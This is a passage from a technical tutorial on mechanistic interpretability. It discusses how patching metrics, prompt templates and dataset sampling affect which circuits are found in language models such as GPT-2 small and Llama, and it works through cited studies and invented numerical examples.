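Patching in both directions can still miss components in a more complicated structure, such as one that needs any two of four components to work. Noising one component leaves three working, and denoising one restores only one, so single patches reveal none of them. The researcher would have to patch several components together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads already form 10,296 pairs.

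It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller concedes that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model by 2024, and he expects most redundant components to have additive effects, which single patches can detect. Chen and colleagues' OR edges suggest that something close to it occurs in GPT-2 small. But their method places an edge in this group if it misses the noising cut-off, so some of these edges may have small additive effects.

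Mueller's second problem is that dependence is not always transitive in a chain of causes. B can depend on A, and C on B, without C depending on A. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder because the hiker would also have lived without it.

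The same can happen in a network if an early component affects the answer by two routes that cancel. Noising the component changes later components but not the answer. Reversing the patch direction doesn't help, because the component's clean and corrupted values lead to the same answer. A different prompt pair helps only if it changes one route but not the other, which is impossible if both carry the same information from the component.

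Path patching can separate the routes by changing only one of them. The researcher can also use a later component's activation as the metric, as Mueller did to find the missing steps in the numbered-list circuit. He recommends reading each edge in a circuit as a claim about the two components it joins. A chain of edges from A to the answer doesn't show that the answer depends on A, unless all of A's influence must pass through the components in between.

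### What the logit difference cancels

The pair also determines which answers to compare. In IOI, the correct answer is "Mary" for the clean prompt and "John" for a corrupted prompt that reverses the roles. A component that raises both logits equally does not change the difference between them, so the difference is useful for studying how the model chooses between names rather than how it recognises that a name is due.

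For example, suppose the logits are 1 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 3 for all other words combined. The probability of "Mary" is then 11%. A head that adds 2 to the logits of both names raises this probability to 42% but leaves the logit difference at 1. With probability as the metric, the head would seem important for identifying the indirect object.

The logit difference can also give credit to a patch that only damages the model. Suppose it is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A denoising patch that destroys the preference for either name brings it to 0, and its score is

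(0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.5.

This looks like recovery of half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such false positives because the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, and almost any damage will lower that probability. The invented runs below show why the researcher should also look at each answer separately. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities are from those of the clean run. For simplicity, the calculation groups all other words together as one.

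| Run | Probability of "Mary" | Probability of "John" | Logit difference | Score | KL divergence from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88% | 1.6% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 1.6% | 88% | −4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Patch that helps "Mary" | 44.8% | 44.8% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch that damages the output | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.5 | 5.8 |

Both patches score 0.5, but only one makes "Mary" more likely. After the other, the model rarely produces either name. The two patches differ in both the probability of "Mary" and the KL divergence.

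The score of a patch that only does damage depends on the prompt pair. If the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, it favors neither "Mary" nor "John", so the corrupted logit difference is about 0. A denoising patch that destroys all preference between the names then scores (0 − 0) / 4 = 0, which removes the false positive. But a noising patch that does the same scores (4 − 0) / 4 = 1, the same as a patch that removes exactly the information under study.

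If the two prompts swap the correct and incorrect answers, a patch that only destroys the model's preference will score 0.5 in both directions. A score well above 0.5 therefore means the patch has made the model prefer the answer to the prompt that supplied the activation. Damage alone is unlikely to do this consistently, so such scores are stronger evidence that the component carries the relevant information.

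### When probability hides a component

Probability cannot fall below zero, which limits how large a harmful effect it can measure. Zhang and Nanda ran into this limit with heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers that push GPT-2 small away from the right name. When they replaced S2 with the other name, the average probability of the original answer in the corrupted run fell to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03.

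Across all heads, the mean effect on probability was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. To pass the cut-off of two standard deviations, a harmful head needed an effect below

0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027.

This is nearly the largest drop possible. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so only head 10.7 was detected using probability. With Gaussian noise instead of a replacement name, the corrupted probability was 0.13, so it could fall further, and both heads were detected.

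When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Probability missed both harmful heads, while the logit difference detected them. The same happened when they changed only S1 and IO. A thorough corruption can therefore make probability a worse metric, even though it widens the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

These experiments used denoising only. Noising starts from the clean run, where the right answer has a higher probability, and removing a harmful head should raise that probability further. The relevant limit is then 1 instead of 0, so noising will hide a harmful head only if the model already gives the right answer a probability close to 1.

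Probability also exaggerates some helpful effects. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The metric can therefore change where a behaviour seems to take place. Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL and compared the total effect of patching MLPs at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by logit difference.

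Log probability avoids some of these distortions, but it barely changes once the right answer is almost certain. It also rises if a component boosts every name. Accuracy hides partial effects altogether. If four heads each add 1 to a logit difference that starts at −3.5, only the fourth makes the answer correct, so the other three would appear to have no effect.

KL divergence compares the whole output, so it doesn't require a second answer and can detect both helpful and harmful components. But it also reacts to changes unrelated to the task, such as when a head affects which article or adverb might come next. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that some probabilities in Pythia-160M were so small that they were rounded to zero, which made the KL divergence infinite. Computing the logarithms directly from the logits should avoid this.

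Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference for finding components, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. Saving several metrics from the same run takes little extra work, and the researcher should record at least the log probability of each answer and the logit difference.

### Why a small gap produces extreme scores

Dividing by a small gap between the clean and corrupted results inflates a patch's score. Averaging the raw effects before dividing keeps small gaps from distorting the mean, but scores for single pairs can still be misleading.

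Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied the same problem in tests of whole circuits. They keep a circuit's edges active, fix all other edges at their corrupted activations, and compare the gap that the circuit produces with the full model's gap:

unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's gap / full model's gap)|.

A perfect circuit has an unfaithfulness score of 0. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks uses pairs in which only the first noun changes number, such as "The books from the shelves" and "The book from the shelves". The metric is the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. In GPT-2 small, most pairs had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. Wu and colleagues had searched for a separate circuit for every pair, so the high score was not caused by an average circuit fitting that pair badly. The same pair scored only 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit and around 80 with a larger one.

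Very high scores usually occurred where the full model's gap was close to zero. The absolute error (the difference between the circuit's gap and the model's) tended to be smaller for those pairs, so the high scores came mainly from dividing by a gap near zero, not from wildly different outputs.

Dividing by a small gap doesn't necessarily produce a large score, because the ratio would stay the same if all contributions shrank in proportion to the gap. Wu and colleagues found that contributions shrink unevenly, which they call selective contribution scaling. The contributions of the most important edges differ a lot between a pair with a large gap and one with a small gap, while those of the minor edges differ little.

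In the following invented example, the circuit keeps the main edges and leaves out the minor ones, which work slightly against the right answer.

| | Main edges | Minor edges | Full model's gap | Circuit's gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with a large gap | 0.42 | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Pair with a small gap | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2 |

The circuit is off by 0.02 on both pairs, but its score is 40 times as high on the second. If the edges' contributions added up and all had the same sign, the circuit's gap would lie between zero and the full gap, so unfaithfulness could not exceed 1. Scores of 20 or 80 suggest that some of the missing edges oppose the others, or that the edges interact.

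Wu and colleagues found the same correlations in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on subject-verb agreement, IOI and continuing a range of years. The evidence for selective contribution scaling is correlational, and it concerns circuits, not patches of single components. But the denominator affects the score in the same way in both cases, so when one pair gives an extreme score, it is worth checking the raw effect before drawing a conclusion about the component.

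Pairs that reverse the answer usually help, because the clean and corrupted logit differences lie on opposite sides of zero. The gap can still be small if the edit barely changes the model's output. Wu and colleagues found a negative gap in rare cases, meaning that the logit difference in favour of the right answer was lower on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. Dividing by a negative gap reverses the sign of every effect, so a helpful component appears harmful.

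Setting a minimum gap removes these cases, but it also limits the results to prompts where the edit strongly changes the model's preference. A researcher who wants to keep the weaker pairs can report their effects in logits, along with the size of each gap.

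## Deciding which templates and variants to put in one dataset

If all the pairs come from one template, patching finds a circuit for that template and doesn't show whether the model handles other wordings the same way. More templates cover more of the task, but the researcher then averages each effect over all of them. If the model processes some templates differently, the average can combine components that the model never uses together on any single prompt.

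The following invented example has four edges and two templates, A and B. The last two columns give the average effect when half of the pairs come from A and when 90% do.

| Edge | Effect in A | Effect in B | Average, 50% A | Average, 90% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |

With a cut-off of 0.2, the balanced dataset gives a circuit of edges 1, 2 and 3. No prompt uses both edge 2 and edge 3, and the circuit leaves out edge 4, which has the largest effect in each template. The unbalanced dataset gives edges 1, 2 and 4, which is the circuit for template A, but the researcher would report it as the circuit for both templates.

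### Mixing two tasks on purpose

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests what happens when a dataset contains prompts that rely on two different mechanisms, using IOI and three other tasks. In entity binding, the prompt places objects in lettered boxes, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". Arithmetic consists of sums such as "10 + 50 =". In sequence completion, a list of names repeats and stops one name early.

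They scored the edges with EAP-IG, kept the top 5%, and measured faithfulness on 200 held-out prompts from each task. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than setting every edge to its corrupted activation. Scores can be negative or above 1. The table gives the results for arithmetic and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
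|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found from that task alone. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one, and 2% in neither. This suggests that the model does not use one mechanism for both tasks, though someone who saw only the mixed circuit's two scores could easily conclude that it does.

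Faithfulness doesn't reveal the mixture because it rarely drops when a circuit includes unnecessary edges. An edge that matters only for entity binding has little effect on a sum, so a large enough circuit can include both sets of edges. Llama has roughly a million edges, so a circuit made of the top 5% has about 50,000.

The mixture doesn't have to be balanced. When IOI made up 30% of a mixture with sequence completion, the circuit found in GPT-2 small was 88% as faithful on IOI as one found from IOI alone. At 40%, the two circuits were equally faithful.

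Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tested with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with the cruder EAP. In one of the two exceptions, arithmetic with entity binding in Llama, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect an arithmetic circuit. In the other, the two single-task circuits already worked partly on each other's prompts. The pattern also appeared when they patched every edge in GPT-2 small directly, though they did this for only one pair of tasks. High faithfulness therefore can't rule out a mixture, though not every mixture produces it.

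### Changing the wording within one task

Researchers often mix several versions of one task in a dataset. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks: 7 for IOI, 17 for entity binding, 5 for arithmetic and 3 for sequence completion. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it only on variants of the same task that differed along one dimension, such as the number of people, the word order, or whether people are identified by names or letters.

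To decide whether the circuit from variant *i* transfers to variant *j*, they calculated

shortfall = faithfulness of *j*'s own circuit on *j* − faithfulness of *i*'s circuit on *j*.

A transfer counts as a failure if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. To estimate the floor for one variant, they drew two random resamples of its test prompts, measured the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences. Each comparison uses the higher of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

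Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs. In sequence completion, a longer pattern made no difference, so changing the prompts doesn't always require a new circuit.

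The largest failures came from changing the queried object. Rai and colleagues used prompts that listed eight objects in eight boxes and asked about one of the objects. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first object scored only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, while the eighth object's own circuit scored 0.93. The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but its table gives 0.80. The circuit for the eighth object scored 1.22 on prompts about the first, so this pair counts as a one-way transfer.

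IOI has a similar asymmetry. In Llama, the circuit for two-person sentences scored 0.57 on three-person sentences, while the three-person circuit scored 0.98 on both. The harder variant may need everything the easier one does and more, so a researcher who studies only the easier one could miss part of the mechanism.

Not every one-way transfer supports that reading, since a circuit can fail to transfer simply because it is poor. Qwen's circuit for lists of three objects scored only 0.41 on its own prompts and between 0.40 and 0.82 on lists of other lengths, mostly slightly higher than on its own. It still failed all six transfers because the other circuits scored much higher on their own prompts. These six pairs are better evidence of one circuit's poor quality than of differences between mechanisms.

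The criterion is also lenient in that it penalises only scores that are too low. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, nearly twice the full model's gap, and this still counts as a successful transfer. The noise floor covers variation in the test prompts but not in the 600 prompts used to find the circuit, although that variation could also change the result.

The seven failures in both directions are stronger evidence. In all three models, IOI circuits failed to transfer between sentences with names and sentences such as "Person X gave a drink to Person". In Llama, they also failed to transfer between three-person sentences and two-person sentences with an extra clause about the indirect object. The other three failures were in entity binding and all involved the eighth object. One was marginal, with a shortfall of 5.9 points in one direction against a floor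 of 5.3.

Besides changing the names, the letter prompts end in "Person" instead of "to", so the model predicts the answer from a different word. A version that ends in "Person" but uses ordinary names would help separate the two changes.

### Keeping the corruption the same across variants

Different corrupted prompts reveal different heads even when the clean prompts are identical, so variants are comparable only if the researcher corrupts them in the same way. Rai and colleagues mostly did this. In every entity-binding variant with lettered boxes, they replaced the box named in the question with a letter that was not in the prompt, so a difference in corruption method can't explain the failures between object positions. But this edit always comes after the list, so all these circuits leave out whatever the model computes while processing the list.

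For most IOI variants, they replaced S2 with a new name. In the three-person sentences, they replaced two names because there are two givers. The failure of circuits to transfer between three-person sentences and sentences with an extra clause could therefore come from the difference in sentences, the difference in corruption, or both. The corruption method for sequence completion also changed with the length of the pattern, but those circuits still transferred.

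The written rule takes replacements from a fixed list of names and doesn't mention a separate list of letters for the letter prompts. If "Person X" became "Person Alice", the edit would also have changed the kind of label, from a letter to a name, which could explain part of the difference between the circuits.

### When pooling gives a worse circuit

Standard IOI datasets combine sentences that name the indirect object first with sentences that name the subject first. In GPT-2 small, the scores of Rai and colleagues show a cost to this:

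| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness, indirect object first | Faithfulness, subject first | Faithfulness, both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Subject first | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Both orders | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The circuit found from the combined data did worse on each order than the circuit found from that order alone. Even on the combined test prompts, it did worse than the circuit found only from subject-first sentences. This didn't happen in Qwen, so pooling doesn't always make the circuit worse.

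The pooled test score also hides the weakest result. The combined circuit scored 0.73 overall but 0.40 on sentences that name the indirect object first. For all seven IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, the pooled score was within 0.03 of the score on subject-first sentences, so subject-first sentences must largely determine the pooled score. The test set may contain more of them, or their clean-corrupted gaps may be larger. Reporting a separate score for each order would avoid the problem in either case.

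### Letting the attribution scores form the groups

Templates are a human way of dividing up prompts, and the model may divide them differently. Rai and colleagues therefore tried to group prompts by how the model processes them, in four steps:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
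4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

This worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. In GPT-2 small, the circuits from the IOI groups were faithful on IOI prompts but had close to zero faithfulness on almost all sequence-completion prompts, and the reverse held for the other groups. Circuits from random groups of the same size worked on both tasks.

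Within a single task, the results were weaker. The automatic rule for choosing the number of groups typically returned about ten when there were only two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues set the number to match the variants. With that setting, in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, all of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant. The circuits from these groups clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, though random groups also showed a boundary in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

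A clean split into groups doesn't show that the model uses different mechanisms either. In Llama, 199 of 200 sequence-completion prompts with the shortest pattern formed their own group, even though the circuits for all pattern lengths transfer to one another. The groups come from patching scores, so they can also reflect differences in how the researcher corrupted the prompts.

The number of groups depends on how similar two prompts have to be to count as alike. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Sun scored the edges of Gemma-2 2B on each type and linked types whose scores had a rank correlation above a threshold. A threshold of 0.6 produced about five groups, such as sums of equally long numbers and sums whose first number is longer, while a threshold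 of 0.4 produced only one.

The finer division matches a difference in behaviour, though neither threshold is the correct one. The model's accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20% when Sun swapped the lengths of the two numbers, for example from a long number plus a short one to a short number plus a long one. Behavioural differences like this give a researcher a reason to keep groups separate that the scores alone do not.

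### Agreement templates that share almost no edges

Wu and colleagues looked for template differences by finding a separate circuit for every prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they took 1,000 prompts from a set of 30 templates and chose a circuit size at which average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2. They calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits and found that the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost no shared edges between circuits from different groups.

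Their templates also differ in where the edit falls. One pair changes "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The senator likes to watch television shows and", so the model has to carry the grammatical number from the start of the sentence to the end. Another changes "The teachers the parent" to "The teachers the parents". Only the last word differs here, so the number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb.

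The changed noun is the last word of the prompt in 12 of the 30 templates. In those pairs, there is no later position for attention heads to move the noun's grammatical number to, so patching would find different edges even if the model had a single mechanism for agreement. Wu and colleagues attribute the two groups to the templates without testing whether the noun's position explains them. A fairer comparison would change the first noun in every template.

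The division was less clear in another task, where the model continues a range of years. The "templates" there differ in one digit of the starting year, and the circuits changed gradually from one digit to the next, so any boundary between groups would be arbitrary.

Wu and colleagues also asked whether a different kind of training could make a model reuse one circuit for all templates. They examined small code-writing models that Gao and colleagues had trained with most weights set to zero, because earlier work had found that this sparsity makes circuits smaller. The two tasks were closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it and predicting what follows "else" or "elif" in Python.

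The fairest comparison is between a normal model and a sparse model with similar test losses. For quotation marks, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 in the normal model and 0.31 in the sparse one. For "else" and "elif", the average was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models, those with fewer non-zero weights had more overlap between templates, but they also had more overlap between the two unrelated tasks. They may have to reuse the same components regardless of the task.

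### Does a task-wide circuit exist?

Researchers have responded to these results in two ways. Rai and colleagues recommend finding one circuit for each group of prompts that the model processes in the same way. They report that Franco and colleagues (2026) also found several circuits for IOI and favour finding circuits for individual prompts, with representative circuits standing for larger sets of prompts. On this view, a single circuit for the whole task is too broad a target.

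Wu and colleagues doubt that smaller targets solve the problem. People can express a task in endless ways, so nobody can study every template, and a circuit found from known templates is not guaranteed to hold for new ones. This matters most to researchers who want to control a model by changing a circuit, because a change that works on every template they tested could fail, or have the opposite effect, on a wording they didn't think of.

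The argument is right about guarantees, but endless templates don't imply endless circuits. In their own agreement data, 30 templates produced only two clear groups. Rai and colleagues found that, in Llama, circuits from three phrasings of an addition problem all scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on the prompts for the other phrasings. If most new templates fall into known groups, a small number of circuits could cover most of a task.

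The two studies also measure different things. Wu and colleagues mainly compare which edges the circuits contain, while Rai and colleagues test whether one circuit can do another's job. Circuits can share few edges and still do the same job, so the transfer tests bear more directly on whether a task needs several circuits. A natural next step is to run those tests between the two groups of agreement templates, with the edit in the same place in each.

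### Combining and reporting templates

It is safest to analyze each template separately before pooling them. With attribution patching, this takes hardly any extra computation, because the method already scores each pair separately and the scores only need to be averaged by template. The templates should use the same corruption method, place the edit in the same grammatical role, and have equal numbers of pairs after the competence filter.

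The researcher should then test each template's circuit on held-out pairs from all the other templates. If two circuits work on each other's prompts, the researcher can reasonably pool the templates. If only one circuit works on the other's prompts, the researcher should first check how well the failing circuit does on its own prompts, and add edges if it does badly there. If neither works, the templates should stay separate. Scores far above 1 should also count as failures, since the circuit is not reproducing what the model does.

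When pooling templates, it helps to average the raw effects within each template and divide by that template's mean gap before averaging over templates, so that each template counts equally. Suppose the mean gap is 6 in template A and 2 in template B, and one edge accounts for the whole gap in B but does nothing in A. Pooling the raw effects gives (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, a quarter of the mean gap of 4 across both templates. Averaging the normalised scores gives (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.

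Even this average is the same for an edge that has half the effect in both templates as for one that has the full effect in one template and none in the other. The researcher should therefore keep the scores for each template next to the average and mark edges whose scores change sign between templates. Edges that pass the cut-off in every template are the best candidates for a shared mechanism, while the rest are specific to particular templates.

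Researchers should report which templates they used, how they chose them, the number of pairs from each, and the circuit's faithfulness on each. One way to decide when to stop adding templates is to write new ones until a circuit already found works on several in a row. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the earlier templates would write the new ones, because a single author tends to reuse the same sentence structures.

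## Checking whether another sample of pairs gives the same circuit

A researcher who generates a fresh set of pairs from the same templates will get slightly different patching effects, and sometimes a different circuit. The circuit is therefore an estimate based on a sample, much like the result of an opinion poll. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the quantity behind it as each edge's mean effect over the whole distribution of pairs that the researcher could have drawn. The average over the *n* pairs in the dataset estimates that mean, and its typical error is

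standard error = σ / √*n*,

where σ is the standard deviation of the edge's effect from pair to pair.

In an invented example, an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.30 across pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.30 / 10 = 0.03, so about 95% of samples give a mean within 0.06 of the true one. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.0095, so ten times as much data makes the estimate only about three times as precise.

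The formula assumes that the pairs are independent draws, but pairs from the same template resemble each other. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 10 templates, and the edge's mean effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.20. That leaves a standard deviation of about 0.22 within each template. As an estimate for all templates of this kind, the average then has a standard error of

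√(0.20² / 10 + 0.22² / 1,000) ≈ 0.064,

almost seven times the figure from the simple formula. Generating more pairs from the same 10 templates barely reduces it, whereas writing 10 more templates would.

### How a cut-off turns small changes into different edges

An error of 0.03 hardly matters for the score itself, but a circuit includes an edge or leaves it out. With a cut-off of 0.20 and the same standard deviation of 0.30, independent samples would select edges this often:

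| True mean effect | Selected with 100 pairs | Selected with 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | almost always | almost always |
| 0.21 | 63% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.19 | 37% | 15% |
| 0.10 | almost never | almost never |

Using more pairs reduces the number of borderline edges, but an edge exactly at the cut-off is still selected only about half the time. If 10 edges lie far above the cut-off and 20 lie right on it, each sample selects the first 10 and about half of the others. Two circuits found this way, with the same model, task and templates, share about 15 edges out of about 25 that appear in at least one of them, a Jaccard index of about 0.6.

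Keeping the top *k* edges has the same problem, because two edges with nearly equal scores can swap ranks. If two circuits of 20 edges have 16 in common, their Jaccard index is 16/24 = 0.67.

### Resampling the pairs

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much effects vary between pairs by patching every edge in GPT-2 small separately on each pair, both for IOI and for the task of continuing a range of years. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across pairs was often about half its mean. Because these were real patches, the spread reflects differences between the pairs rather than approximation error. With EAP, which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

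The spread alone doesn't support their inference that finding a stable circuit from a limited sample is precarious, because averaging over pairs reduces the effect of that spread. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 1,000 independent pairs bring the standard error down to about 3% of the mean. The circuit becomes unstable when many edges have scores close to the cut-off.

To test this directly, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard statistical method for simulating new samples from existing data. They made 100 datasets by drawing pairs at random from the original dataset, with replacement, so in each one some pairs appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits. They also tried new datasets from the same generator and paraphrased prompts.

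The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits, followed by the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Llama is Llama-3.2-1B, and Llama-Instruct is the version trained to follow instructions.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.22 |
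| Years, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.18 | 0.85 / 0.17 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.89 / 0.01 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.88 / 0.16 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.18 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.06 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.77 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.74 | not tested |

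Averaged over all rows, the overlap is 0.56 for the bootstrap and 0.79 for new datasets. It is 0.80 for paraphrases, but that average excludes the agreement task. On the five rows that all three methods cover, the average overlap is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The circuit errors on those rows are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15, so paraphrasing has no real advantage over new datasets, although the published average errors, 0.15 for paraphrases and 0.30 for new datasets, suggest one.

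Méloux and colleagues attribute the low overlap under bootstrap resampling to sampling noise, and take the higher overlap for new datasets as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust. But two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The circuit error for IOI in Llama also drops from 0.66 to 0.15 between the two experiments, which resampling alone is unlikely to cause. Another setting, such as dataset size, probably differed too, so the table can't show that resampling lowers overlap more than new data does.

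The Llama models' agreement circuits give a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of prompts or more, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable a working circuit would be. The GPT-2 agreement circuit overlaps perfectly across samples because it consists of a single edge.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of their own eight cases, only the single-edge circuit passes. A fixed threshold also favours large circuits. Two random circuits have a Jaccard index of about 0.03 if each contains 5% of a model's edges and about 0.33 if each contains 50%, and two circuits that contain every edge always score 1. It helps to report the size of the circuits and how often each edge was selected.

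### Changing the method on the same pairs

Some variation comes from the settings of the method rather than the sample. For the year task in Llama-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 28 edges by summing EAP-IG scores and using average activations as replacements. They then changed both settings together, taking the median score and using activations from the corrupted prompt, and found a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits share three edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086.

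Changing only the replacement activations gave a circuit of 16 edges, with an index of 0.571. Since 16/28 = 0.571, all 16 edges must also be in the 28-edge circuit. Most of the overlap was lost only when the median was used as well. Yet all three circuits had nearly the same error, between 0.19 and 0.20.

Larger datasets can't remove such differences, because each setting defines a somewhat different quantity to estimate. The same is true of noise strength when the researcher corrupts prompts with Gaussian noise. Méloux and colleagues tried nine strengths from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. The selected edges changed with the strength, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2.

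They also varied several settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the circuits vary within a small part of the model. Few edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The text gives the number as seven, but the accompanying table lists four. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5%.

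### A scoring method that varies less

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the variation by improving the scores. For each of three tasks, they took four subsets of 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit from each subset, and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. They treated each template separately, so differences between templates could not affect the comparison.

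Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), modifies EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and measure the gradient at each step. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation:

EAP-IG score = (total change in activation) × (average gradient).

CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step, then adds up the results:

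CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient at the step × change in activation during the step).

The two scores differ when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose an activation *a* contributes *a*² to the output, and it rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays at 1. Patching it changes the output by 1. The gradient, 2*a*, averages 1 in the first half and 2 in the second, so EAP-IG gives a score of 1.5. CEAP leaves out the second half, where the activation doesn't change, and gives the correct score of 1. If another edge contributes 1.2, EAP-IG ranks the two edges in the wrong order.

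Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions, and that EAP-IG does not. The proof doesn't cover contributions that interact, as they often do in a language model. In GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. The two methods' circuits were also about equally faithful, which matters because a method that always selected the same irrelevant edges would have perfect overlap.

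The proof doesn't fully explain the improvement. An error that is the same on every pair would distort the ranking but not make it change from sample to sample. CEAP can reduce the variation only if EAP-IG's errors differ between pairs.

### Different edges with the same performance

Circuits that reliably differ in their edges may still share a mechanism. When two edges are redundant, a small change in the data can change which one ACDC keeps, and so can a change in its search order.

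Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by varying how common the prompt words were while keeping the task the same. The model sees five unrelated words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to copy the sixth. In the corrupted prompt, five random words replace the repeated ones. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band, defined by how often words occur in the Pythia models' training data. The bands contain only lowercase words and have the same mix of word lengths.

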